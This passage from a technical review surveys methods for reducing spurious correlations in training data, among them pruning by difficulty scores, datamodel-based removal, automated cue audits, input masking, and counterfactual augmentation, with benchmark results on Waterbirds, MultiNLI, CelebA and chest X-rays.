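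2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable examples and return to step 2, until the dataset reaches a target size or too few predictable examples remain.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI, from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. They then tested models on HANS, a set of pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. Training on the filtered data instead of the full dataset raised accuracy on the three types of pair in HANS from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%. Models trained on a random subset of the same size scored 56.6%, 19.6%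 and 13.8%, so the choice of examples mattered. On most of their other tests the filtered data made little difference, and on some it gave slightly worse results than the full dataset.

The weakness of this approach is that a clear core feature can also make an example predictable. A linear classifier on good features would recognise a gull on the open sea by its shape as well as by the water, and AFLite would discard the image in either case.

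### Removing the hardest examples

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) recommends removing hard examples. Mulchandani and Kim began by testing which examples teach a network to use a spurious cue.

They first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and computed each image's EL2N error after the tenth epoch. CIFAR-10 has no strong spurious features, so they took this error as a measure of how hard the core feature was to learn. They then made two versions of the training set, drawing a vertical line through the middle of the 100 easiest images of one class in the first version and the 100 hardest in the second. In each version, the line appeared in 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. After training a new network on each version, they drew the same line on every test image of a different class and counted how many images each network assigned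 to the class that had the line in training.

The line misled the network on almost none of the test images when it was in the 100 easiest images, and on almost all of them when it was in the 100 hardest. Making the line more prominent did not change the result for the easy images. In repeat experiments with images of intermediate difficulty, reliance on the line grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

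The network trained with the line in easy images used it at first but stopped in the second half of training, whereas the network trained with the line in hard images continued to rely on it as much or more. A plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever lowers the loss. A clear photograph of a truck soon has a low loss without the line, but for a blurred or unusual one, the line may be the quickest way to the right answer.

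Mulchandani and Kim found the same contrast in text. They removed all MultiNLI pairs with negation words, which left 191,504 pairs, and then added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradicting pairs. Worst-group accuracy here is the accuracy on test pairs that end in "never" but belong to the other two classes.

| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
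| 100 easiest contradicting pairs | 55.22% |
| 100 hardest contradicting pairs | 1.04% |

The last two rows have the same bias level. "Never" appears only in contradicting pairs, so P(a | y)/P(a) is 191,504/57,498 = 3.33 whichever 100 pairs contain it. Counting how often a cue occurs with a label therefore cannot distinguish a dataset that ruins a model from one that does modest damage. Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with simple core features do not contribute to spurious correlations, but the 100 easiest pairs still lowered accuracy by 12 points.

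They next reversed the experiment by removing examples. They trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA, using a training set in which some of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network often misclassified women with glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses improved accuracy on these women considerably, while removing the easiest 97% did not improve it.

### Cues that a score can and cannot identify

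In that experiment, the researchers knew who wore glasses. A developer who does not know the cue has to find the harmful examples from their scores alone, and the way to do this depends on the cue's strength.

If a cue is strong and appears in most of a class, the network learns it early, and every example that contains it soon looks easy. Mulchandani and Kim call such a cue identifiable, because examples without it get high difficulty scores. Methods such as Just Train Twice depend on this. In MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the data contained almost half of the examples with the cue, and the hardest quarter contained 15% of them.

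If the cue is weaker or rarer, like the glasses in the CelebA experiment, examples that contain it are spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. The scores then cannot be used to find the people who wear glasses, even when half of the men do. The network can still learn the cue. In two versions of the CIFAR-10 experiment with lines in randomly chosen images, the line misled the network on 58% of test images when the scores could be used to find the training images that contained it, and on 14% when they could not.

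The two cases call for different ways of pruning:

- For an unidentifiable cue, the developer removes the same share of the hardest examples from every class. Some of these contain the cue, and they are the harmful ones. No group labels are necessary.
- For an identifiable cue, this rule would mostly remove examples without the cue, such as waterbirds on land. The developer therefore needs group labels and removes the hardest examples only from the groups in which the cue agrees with the label.

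Mulchandani and Kim tested pruning without group labels on the CelebA task and on Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs in 15 classes with strong spurious features. From Hard ImageNet, they used ski pictures full of snow and trees and a few dog-sled pictures with as little of either as possible. Removing a small share of the hardest images improved accuracy on women with glasses and reduced the number of dog sleds the network classified as skis. They did not tune the training settings for these tests.

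The experiments on identifiable cues used group labels on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, training examples were also pruned until both classes were the same size. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% (98.1%) | 65.9% (82.8%) |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% (93.3%) | 72.6% (78.6%) |
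| Group DRO | 86.0% (93.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 90.2% (97.0%) | 71.5% (82.5%) |
| Pruning the hardest examples with the cue | 90.9% (92.5%) | 75.9% (81.1%) |

NC State (2025), the researchers' university, said in a press release that the technique had no significant adverse effects. Average accuracy fell by less than two points on MultiNLI but by almost six on Waterbirds, so the claim fits the MultiNLI results better.

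Balancing also accounts for part of the Waterbirds result. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, group subsampling alone reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, so choosing the hardest images may add little. On MultiNLI, group subsampling reached only 68.9%, about seven points below pruning by difficulty. The two papers used different settings, but from these figures, selective removal seems most useful where balancing would discard too much data.

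Developers may not know which case applies, because checking whether a cue is spread evenly across the scores requires knowing which examples contain it. Mistakenly applying the rule for unidentifiable cues to Waterbirds would remove many of the 240 images in which the bird does not match the background.

### Keeping the hardest examples

Other researchers advise keeping hard examples. They study coresets, small subsets of a training set that developers use in place of the whole set to save computation. Developers usually judge a coreset by average accuracy, but *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers.

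Dharmasiri and colleagues carried out the broadest study of the problem, with ten datasets, five difficulty scores and five policies for choosing which examples to keep. Three of the scores come from a network's behaviour in training: the uncertainty of its predictions, the number of times it learned an example and then forgot it, and EL2N. The other two measure how far an example lies from typical ones in the feature space of a pretrained network. The policies kept the hardest examples, the easiest, those near the median, a mixture from all levels of difficulty, or a random sample. In each case the researchers kept the classes as equal in size as the data allowed.

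The scores based on training behaviour strongly affected the bias level. In the version of UrbanCars whose cue is an accompanying object, a random 10% of the data had a bias level of 1.92. Keeping the examples with the highest EL2N scores lowered it to 1.54, and keeping those with the lowest raised it to 2.0, the maximum for two equal classes. With one distance-based score, the bias level stayed between 1.92 and 1.93 under every policy. A developer who wants a smaller dataset and knows nothing about its cues is therefore less likely to strengthen them with a distance-based score, but also less likely to weaken them.

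The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after training on 40% of each dataset. Group-balanced selection is the only policy that uses group labels.

| Dataset | Random | Highest EL2N | Lowest EL2N | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| UrbanCars | 44.8 | 52.0 | 15.6 | 64.0 |
| UrbanCars (object) | 52.0 | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.6 |
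| UrbanCars (both) | 16.8 | 23.2 | 7.2 | 50.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| NICO-spurious | 44.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Keeping the hardest examples beat random selection on six datasets, tied on one and lost on three, two of which are text datasets. On CelebA, keeping the easiest examples was best by a wide margin, even though Mulchandani and Kim count its hair-colour cue as identifiable. Class balancing may explain part of this exception. Half of a 40% subset is more than 32,000 images, which exceeds the number of blond people in the dataset. Keeping the easiest examples therefore probably retained all 1,387 blond men and discarded only people who were not blond.

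Keeping the hardest examples helped only when the subset was larger than about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and about 40% on MetaShift and CivilComments. Smaller subsets of hard examples had the lowest bias levels of all, but training on them sharply reduced both average and worst-group accuracy, so a lower bias level does not guarantee a more robust model.

Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with the same number of images from each group and varied only the difficulty of the images. On Waterbirds and the object version of UrbanCars, choosing the hardest images from each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing random or easy ones. The hardest images include mislabelled ones and ones too unusual for the network to learn anything general from. Leaving out the hardest 3% of images helped in some of the smallest subsets, such as those with 2% and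 5% of Waterbirds, although it slightly raised the bias level.

Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that a developer without group labels should favour hard examples and keep enough data for the model to match the accuracy of one trained on a random subset of the same size.

### Two kinds of difficulty in one score

Mulchandani and Kim recommend removing the hardest examples of every class when a cue is unidentifiable, and Dharmasiri and colleagues recommend keeping them. The two recommendations are compatible once one asks why an example is hard. A waterbird can have a high score because the bird is hard to recognise or because the background is land. EL2N combines both reasons in one number, although they have opposite consequences for training:

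| Image | EL2N when the cue is strong | Likely effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Typical waterbird on water | Low | Little |
| Unusual waterbird on water | Low to moderate | More reliance on the background |
| Typical waterbird on land | High | Less reliance on the background |
| Unusual waterbird on land | Very high | Less reliance, unless the image is mislabelled or too unusual |

When the cue is strong, the background mostly determines an example's score. The highest scores go mainly to waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which a developer should keep. When the cue is weak, it barely changes the score. High scores then go to examples whose core features are hard to learn, whether or not they contain the cue, so removing these examples removes the harmful ones.

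This also helps explain why equally balanced subsets can differ. A subset of the hardest images from every group includes the hardest waterbirds on water, which Mulchandani and Kim found most harmful.

In the idealised network of Fazla and Hashemi, a strong and frequent cue initially keeps the loss below log 2 on majority examples and above it on minority ones. With two classes, this loss corresponds to an EL2N score of 0.71. At that stage, even the most typical gull on land therefore scores higher than the most unusual waterbird on water. Fazla and Hashemi also compared EL2N scores on Waterbirds with and without the backgrounds, and the same bird's score changed considerably.

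### Scoring the core feature and the cue separately

Fazla and Hashemi propose giving every example two scores, one for each kind of difficulty, and their method doesn't need group labels. It begins by training a network f_s to rely on the cue as much as possible. After each pass, every example receives a new weight:

λᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss)

An example with a loss near zero has a weight close to 1, one with the median loss has a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median has a weight of 0.05. So the examples the network already gets right count most in the next pass. Since networks learn the spurious cue first, these are mainly examples in which the cue agrees with the label. This stage lasts a tenth as long as normal training.

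The researchers then freeze f_s and train a second network, f_c, with the loss

ℓ(y, f_c(x) + log f_s(x))

Suppose f_s assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for an image of a waterbird on water. Once its log-probabilities are added to those of f_c, the combined probability of "waterbird" is 0.95 even if f_c favours neither class, so f_c learns little from the image. For a waterbird on land, f_s may assign "waterbird" only 0.05. To raise the combined probability to 0.5, f_c must then favour "waterbird" by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. The background doesn't help it do this, so training pushes f_c to rely on the bird.

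An example's cue score is its average loss under f_s over that network's training, and its core score is the corresponding average for f_c. To check the separation, the researchers computed similar scores from networks trained on Waterbirds backgrounds alone and on birds alone. The cue scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the background scores and 0.57 with the bird scores, where 1 means that two lists of scores are proportional. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, the core scores had a similarity of 0.92 with the bird scores.

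A clustering algorithm divides the examples into those with high cue scores, which probably lack the cue, and those with low ones. The method takes examples at random from the high-score cluster until it has used them all or filled the subset. It then fills any remaining places from the low-score cluster according to the core score. For larger subsets, it takes the examples with the lowest core scores, in line with Mulchandani and Kim's findings. For subsets smaller than 40% of the data, it normally draws from 50 levels of the core score instead, because choosing only easy examples would leave too little variety.

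The following results compare an ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of the data with one trained on all of it. Both training runs corrected for unequal class sizes. Figures are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Worst group, all data | Worst group, selected 10% | Change | Average, all data | Average, selected 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.15 | 91.91 | +10.76 | 97.97 | 92.83 | −5.14 |
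| Coloured digits | 56.61 | 83.37 | +26.76 | 76.01 | 91.76 | +15.75 |
| MetaShift | 73.15 | 79.40 | +6.25 | 87.27 | 84.95 | −2.32 |
| UrbanCars | 66.00 | 84.27 | +18.27 | 83.30 | 86.93 | +3.63 |

Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets. Average accuracy fell on Waterbirds and MetaShift and rose on the other two. On Waterbirds, the new method is competitive with group DRO (91.40%) and with retraining the last layer on balanced data (92.1%), but not clearly better.

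Other ways of choosing 10% of the data gave these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Random | Highest EL2N | Group-balanced, with labels | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.15 | 88.13 | 92.67 | 91.91 |
| Coloured digits | 1.82 | 52.67 | 71.68 | 83.37 |
| MetaShift | 65.97 | 35.19 | 70.14 | 79.40 |
| UrbanCars | 51.07 | 28.53 | 84.00 | 84.27 |

Selecting the examples with the highest EL2N scores worked well on Waterbirds but did worse than random selection on MetaShift and UrbanCars. We would expect this if high scores sometimes identify minority examples and sometimes examples that are merely difficult.

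Much of the gain probably comes from balancing. Ten per cent of Waterbirds is 480 images, twice the 240 in which the bird does not match the background, so a selection that included all 240 would be half minority examples. When Fazla and Hashemi selected 80% of the data, the minority share could be no more than about 6%, and worst-group accuracy was 83.71%, less than three points above standard training. A developer who does not know how large the minority groups are cannot tell what percentage to select.

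To isolate the benefit of the core score, the researchers also gave their method the true groups, so that it only had to choose which majority examples to keep, and compared it with a random choice. On Waterbirds the two performed about equally (92.06% with the core score and 92.67% without). On coloured digits the core score raised worst-group accuracy from 71.68% to 88.26%, although results with the random choice varied by almost 14 points between runs. The choice of majority examples therefore seems to matter much more in some datasets than in others.

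The selected images also helped other networks. Fazla and Hashemi chose the Waterbirds subset with a ResNet-50, and three different architectures trained on it gained between 8 and 16 points. The smaller dataset did not shorten training in these experiments, however, because the researchers made ten times as many passes through it.

### Removing examples by their effect on errors

Difficulty is only an indirect sign of harm. A more direct approach estimates how each training example affects the model's mistakes and removes the examples that make them worse. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, do this with a datamodel, a simple formula that predicts a network's output from the list of examples in its training set:

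output on test example z ≈ Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over the training examples i

The output here is the network's confidence in the correct answer, on a logarithmic scale. Each coefficient τ(z)ᵢ estimates how much training example i adds to that confidence, and a negative coefficient means the example lowers it. Measuring the coefficients directly would require training a great many networks on different subsets of the data, so the researchers estimated them from the gradients of 100 networks, each trained on a random half.

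D3M needs group labels for a validation set but not for the much larger training set. It averages the coefficients within each validation group g to get τ(g)ᵢ, and combines them into a group alignment score:

Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

where both sums run over the groups and ℓ_g is the model's average loss on group g. Groups with a high loss count for more. Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.1 and 1.5, which gives them weights of 0.20 and 0.80. A training photograph that adds 0.3 to the confidence on the first group and takes 0.2 from the second has a score of 0.20 × 0.3 − 0.80 × 0.2 = −0.10. D3M removes every example with a negative score, and the developer then trains a new network in the standard way.

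One test task was to classify people in CelebA as young or old, with gender as the spurious feature. The training set had 40,000 majority and 10,000 minority examples, so balancing would remove 30,000. D3M achieved a higher worst-group accuracy by removing about 10,000. The table compares it with other methods, again in percent.

| Method | CelebA (age) | CelebA (hair) | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
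| Standard training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Group subsampling | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| D3M without group labels | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

D3M beat group subsampling on every task, and by more than eight points on MultiNLI. Its lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is less convincing, because 72.5% is far below what other researchers obtained with group DRO on that dataset. Many of the photographs with the most negative scores also had labelling errors, so some of the improvement may come from cleaner labels.

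The version without group labels looks for validation examples whose predictions depend on unusual parts of the training set. Within each class, it finds the direction in which the lists of coefficients vary most and uses it to split the examples into two groups. This can work only if the examples the model fails on form a coherent group. On MultiNLI, the researchers had to inspect the candidate directions to pick the one that separated pairs with negation from pairs without it.

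*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. A robot's training loss measures how closely it copies the demonstrated actions, which may be a poor guide to whether it completes the task. *CUPID* therefore has the trained robot attempt the task several times and gives each attempt a value of +1 for success or −1 for failure. It estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in every attempt, multiplies that estimate by the attempt's value, and averages the results over all attempts. A demonstration that mainly encouraged the actions in failed attempts gets a low score, and the developer removes it.

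In one experiment, a robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it horizontally if it was free and vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. When tested in front of white, the background that usually went with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. After CUPID removed some demonstrations, mainly horizontal pulls in front of white, the success rate rose to 84%.

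These rates correspond to 11 and 21 successes, each out of only 25 attempts. Another method, which trained a classifier to distinguish successful from failed attempts, seems to have linked failure to the stacked book instead of the background. Methods that favour smooth, consistent demonstrations did not help much either, because they favoured the horizontal pulls.

CUPID required no background labels, but the robot had to be tested where the background was misleading. If it had been tested only in front of backgrounds that matched the correct movement, there would have been few failures from which to identify the harmful demonstrations. In D3M, the annotated validation set serves the same purpose as these tests. The developer also has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the robot. Adding up individual scores also ignores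 interactions between demonstrations, so the estimates become less reliable as more demonstrations are removed.

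## Editing inputs and adding counterexamples

Balancing groups and removing examples leave the remaining images and texts unchanged. A developer can also edit the inputs, for instance by painting over the background behind a bird, or add new examples in which the background points to the wrong label. The developer usually has to know what the spurious cue is to do either, whereas a difficulty score can pick out waterbirds on land even if nobody has thought of backgrounds.

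Even when a spurious cue is known, the images that contain it may still need to be labelled. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, studied chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Drains often appear in X-rays of patients with this diagnosis, so a network can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. To study this, the researchers had to know which images showed a drain, and they published non-expert labels for part of a large X-ray dataset.

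### Finding and naming the cue

An audit looks for cues in a dataset and checks whether a model uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, for example by checking whether the second sentence of a pair contains a negation word. A program can then count how often the pattern occurs in the training set and later check that an edit has removed it.

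The language model generated 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI pairs. The researchers merged duplicates and discarded faulty code, which left 172. They kept patterns whose link with a label was statistically significant in two separate parts of the data, and selected ten. One was negation in the second sentence, which multiplies the odds that a pair is a contradiction by 2.86.

A link in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it, so the audit looks at examples in which the cue is present but the label contradicts it. For a cue linked to label k, it computes

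P(prediction is k | cue present, correct label is not k)

and compares this with the rate of k predictions in a control group without the cue. Suppose a model wrongly answers "contradiction" for 12% of the non-contradicting pairs that contain a negation word and for 5% of those that don't. The difference suggests that negation pushes the model towards "contradiction".

All ten patterns passed this test on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. But a higher error rate can have other causes, since sentences with negation may also be longer or contain other cues. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern with as few changes as possible. A program checked that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked that the correct label had stayed the same. The researchers then measured how far the probability of the cue's label fell. This edit test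 confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Four of the ten show the range:

| Pattern | Linked label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
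| "Always" or similar in the first sentence, "never" or similar in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the strongest link in the data failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation. The result could also reflect a lack of examples, since the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradicting pairs. Removing the pattern changed the probability about as much as removing negation did.

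The edit test is imperfect, since only 94 of the 100 accepted edits that the researchers inspected had kept the correct label. Removing a word can also change other properties of a sentence, and the method often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. The audit finds only cues that can be expressed in a line of code, which excludes most differences in topic or style.

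On CivilComments, the search recovered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had labelled, but missed "male" and "female". Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced using the discovered patterns as group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups.

### Removing the cue from the input

Once developers know the cue and where it appears, they can remove it from images in several ways:

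- Masking covers the cue with a plain colour. A segmentation program outlines the bird, for instance, and everything outside the outline turns grey.
- Cropping cuts the image down to a rectangle around the object. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, describe a system for detecting COVID-19 that crops X-rays around the lungs, which removes text at the borders.
- Inpainting fills the area with plausible new content, such as skin where there was a pen mark.
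- Background replacement pastes the object onto a scene chosen at random.

The first three weaken the cue itself. Swapping in random backgrounds leaves the background just as visible, but it no longer correlates with the label, so this works more like balancing. The equivalent of masking in text is replacing a word with a neutral placeholder.

MaskTune, a method from 2022, tries to mask spurious cues without anyone having to identify them first. It assumes that a network trained in the standard way attends mainly to spurious parts of an image, so it masks those parts and trains the network for one more pass on the masked images. If the network was attending to the object it should classify, MaskTune masks that object instead. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) reports that MaskTune's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds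 was 86.4%, against 74.6% for standard training. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs photographed with different objects, it reached 66.3%, slightly below the 67.0% for standard training.

Even when a developer masks the right area, the rest of the image can contain information about the label. Sourget and colleagues tested how much by masking the parts a doctor would look at. They trained networks on five versions of 93,203 chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset: whole images, images with only the lungs visible, images with only the lungs hidden, images with only a rectangle around the lungs visible, and images with only that rectangle hidden. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

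With the whole rectangle hidden, a network could still detect fluid around the lungs with an AUC of at least 0.85, and pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so the visible edges contained predictive information beyond these three facts. A radiology resident shown a sample of images with the lungs hidden found 2 of the 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are covered.

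The networks trained on whole images also did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. The reason may be partly medical, because fluid collects around the lungs and a tight mask can leave some of it outside. But one network also used pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart, and in other images it used areas near the edges for no apparent reason.

One might expect training on the lungs alone to give a network that works at other hospitals. Sourget and colleagues tested all the networks on whole images from ChestX-ray14, a different dataset:

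| Visible in training | Fluid around the lungs | Pneumonia | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Rectangle around the lungs | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Lungs only | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Everything but the lungs | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Everything outside the rectangle | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Training on whole images gave the best results for these three conditions, and training on the lungs alone gave results close to chance. The comparison puts the networks trained on masked images at a disadvantage, because they were trained without any whole images and then tested on them, but it shows that a developer who masks the training data should plan to mask the images in later use as well.

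A mask can also introduce a new cue. In a second experiment, networks had to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of a hollow inside it. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Networks that saw only the disc reached an AUC of 0.78, and those that saw everything else reached 0.58. These results seemed sound, but a mask cut along the edge of the disc also shows how large the disc is. When the researchers slightly enlarged the masks of one class in the test images, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. A rectangle of the same size in every image would avoid this problem, but it would include some of the surroundings.

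### Text in web images

Developers can also use masks to decide which examples to keep, without training on any masked image. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) did this in *T-MARS* for models such as CLIP, which learn to match web images with their captions. If a book cover's caption is its title, a model can match the two by reading the title and learns little about what objects look like.

The researchers sorted 500 pairs from LAION, a large public collection, by hand:

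| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

Discarding every image whose text matches the caption would remove about 40% of the data, including photographs such as a wine bottle with "vintage" on the label, which also show what a wine bottle looks like. T-MARS is more selective:

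1. A detection program finds the areas of the image that contain text. It doesn't have to read the text, which makes it about ten times cheaper than a program that does.
2. Each area is filled with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. An existing CLIP model measures how well the masked image matches the caption.
4. The half of the pairs with the lowest scores is discarded, and a new model trains on the original, unmasked images of the other half.

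In the hand-sorted sample, this removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched. It kept 46 of the 96 in which both matched, compared with 21 for a filter that discards matching text. The selection is far from exact, since it also removed 76 of the 234 pictures without any text.

Maini and colleagues then trained models on pools of web data and tested them, without further training, on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. All models in a pool had the same training budget, so those with less data trained on each example more often.

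| Filter | LAION, 64 million pairs | DataComp, 128 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| CLIP score without masking | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| Discard images with matching text | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| T-MARS | 32.5% | 33.0% |

In the LAION experiments, which used a ResNet-50, filtering by CLIP score without first masking the text was slightly worse than no filtering, so the gain came from the masking. In a separate experiment with artificial data, adding images in which only the text matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as adding mislabelled images. Images whose text and visual content both matched the caption were as useful as images without text.

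The retained photographs still contain their text, and the researchers measured average accuracy on ordinary photographs. The results therefore show that the models learned better visual features, but not how much they still rely on text when an image contains it.

### When removing a cue lowers accuracy

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing a feature that doesn't determine the label can reduce accuracy, even when the core features determine the label completely and remain intact.

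Their argument concerns models with more parameters than training examples. Suppose an input has three core features, and the correct output is

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, so it adds no information to the core features. The only training example is z = (1, 0, 0), with s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares.

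Without s, the model must give z₁ a weight of 2, and the sum of squares is 4. With s, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum to 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The two models agree on the training example but differ on new inputs:

| Test input | Correct output | Model without s | Model with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |

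The training data contain no information about z₂ and z₃, so the model without s ignores them. Using s amounts to a guess about both, which is right for z₂ and wrong for z₃. Removing s therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's text swaps the two groups here, but its numbers give this result.) Khani and Liang also proved that the labels and the spurious feature alone are not enough to predict the effect of removing that feature. Even if the two are independent in both training and test data, removal can raise or lower the error.

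They looked for the same effect in neural networks trained on 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs. The task was to recognise lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings:

| Group | Share of data | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
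| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Average | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the cue lowered average accuracy by one point, and accuracy for people with both lipstick and earrings by almost eleven. However, it raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points, so a developer who wants to protect the worst group would still remove it. The experiment also removed less than its description suggests, because it withheld only a separate label for earrings. Both networks received the photograph, in which any earrings were still visible.

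In a third experiment, on toxic comments, removal did more damage. The researchers replaced 17 identity words, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder. Accuracy on non-toxic comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing it fell by 40. Some comments are insulting only because of the replaced word. In such cases the word is partly a core feature, and removing it destroys information about the label.

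More data reduces the kind of harm shown in the linear example. When the researchers trained on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew. They also proposed a remedy for developers with plenty of unlabelled data, in which a model that uses the cue labels this data and a model without the cue then trains on it together with the original data. On CelebA, this brought average accuracy back to 83.2% and kept accuracy for people with only earrings at 58.7%.

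### Counterfactual examples

A developer can add examples that contradict the cue instead of removing it. A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example with one thing changed. Given an image of a waterbird on water, a developer can replace the bird with a landbird, which changes the core feature and therefore the label, or replace the water with a forest, which changes the cue but not the label.

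If every Waterbirds image had a perfect counterpart with the other kind of bird, the training set would contain 1,241 waterbirds and 1,241 landbirds on water, and 3,554 of each on land. The bias level would be 1, as with group balancing, but without discarding any images. The new images would also differ from one another, whereas oversampling repeats the same 56 waterbirds on land. Changing the backgrounds instead would give the same bias level but leave more than three landbirds for every waterbird.

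In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) applied the idea to text. They paid people to reverse the sentiment of positive and negative film reviews while changing as little as possible. Everything the editors left alone, such as the film's genre, then appeared equally often with both labels. Kaushik et al. also collected edits of sentence pairs like those in MultiNLI.

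A recurrent network (an older type of language model) trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. The networks trained on the combined data were also less sensitive to genre. Part of the improvement on edited reviews was to be expected, because the edited reviews in the training and test sets were produced by the same kind of editing.

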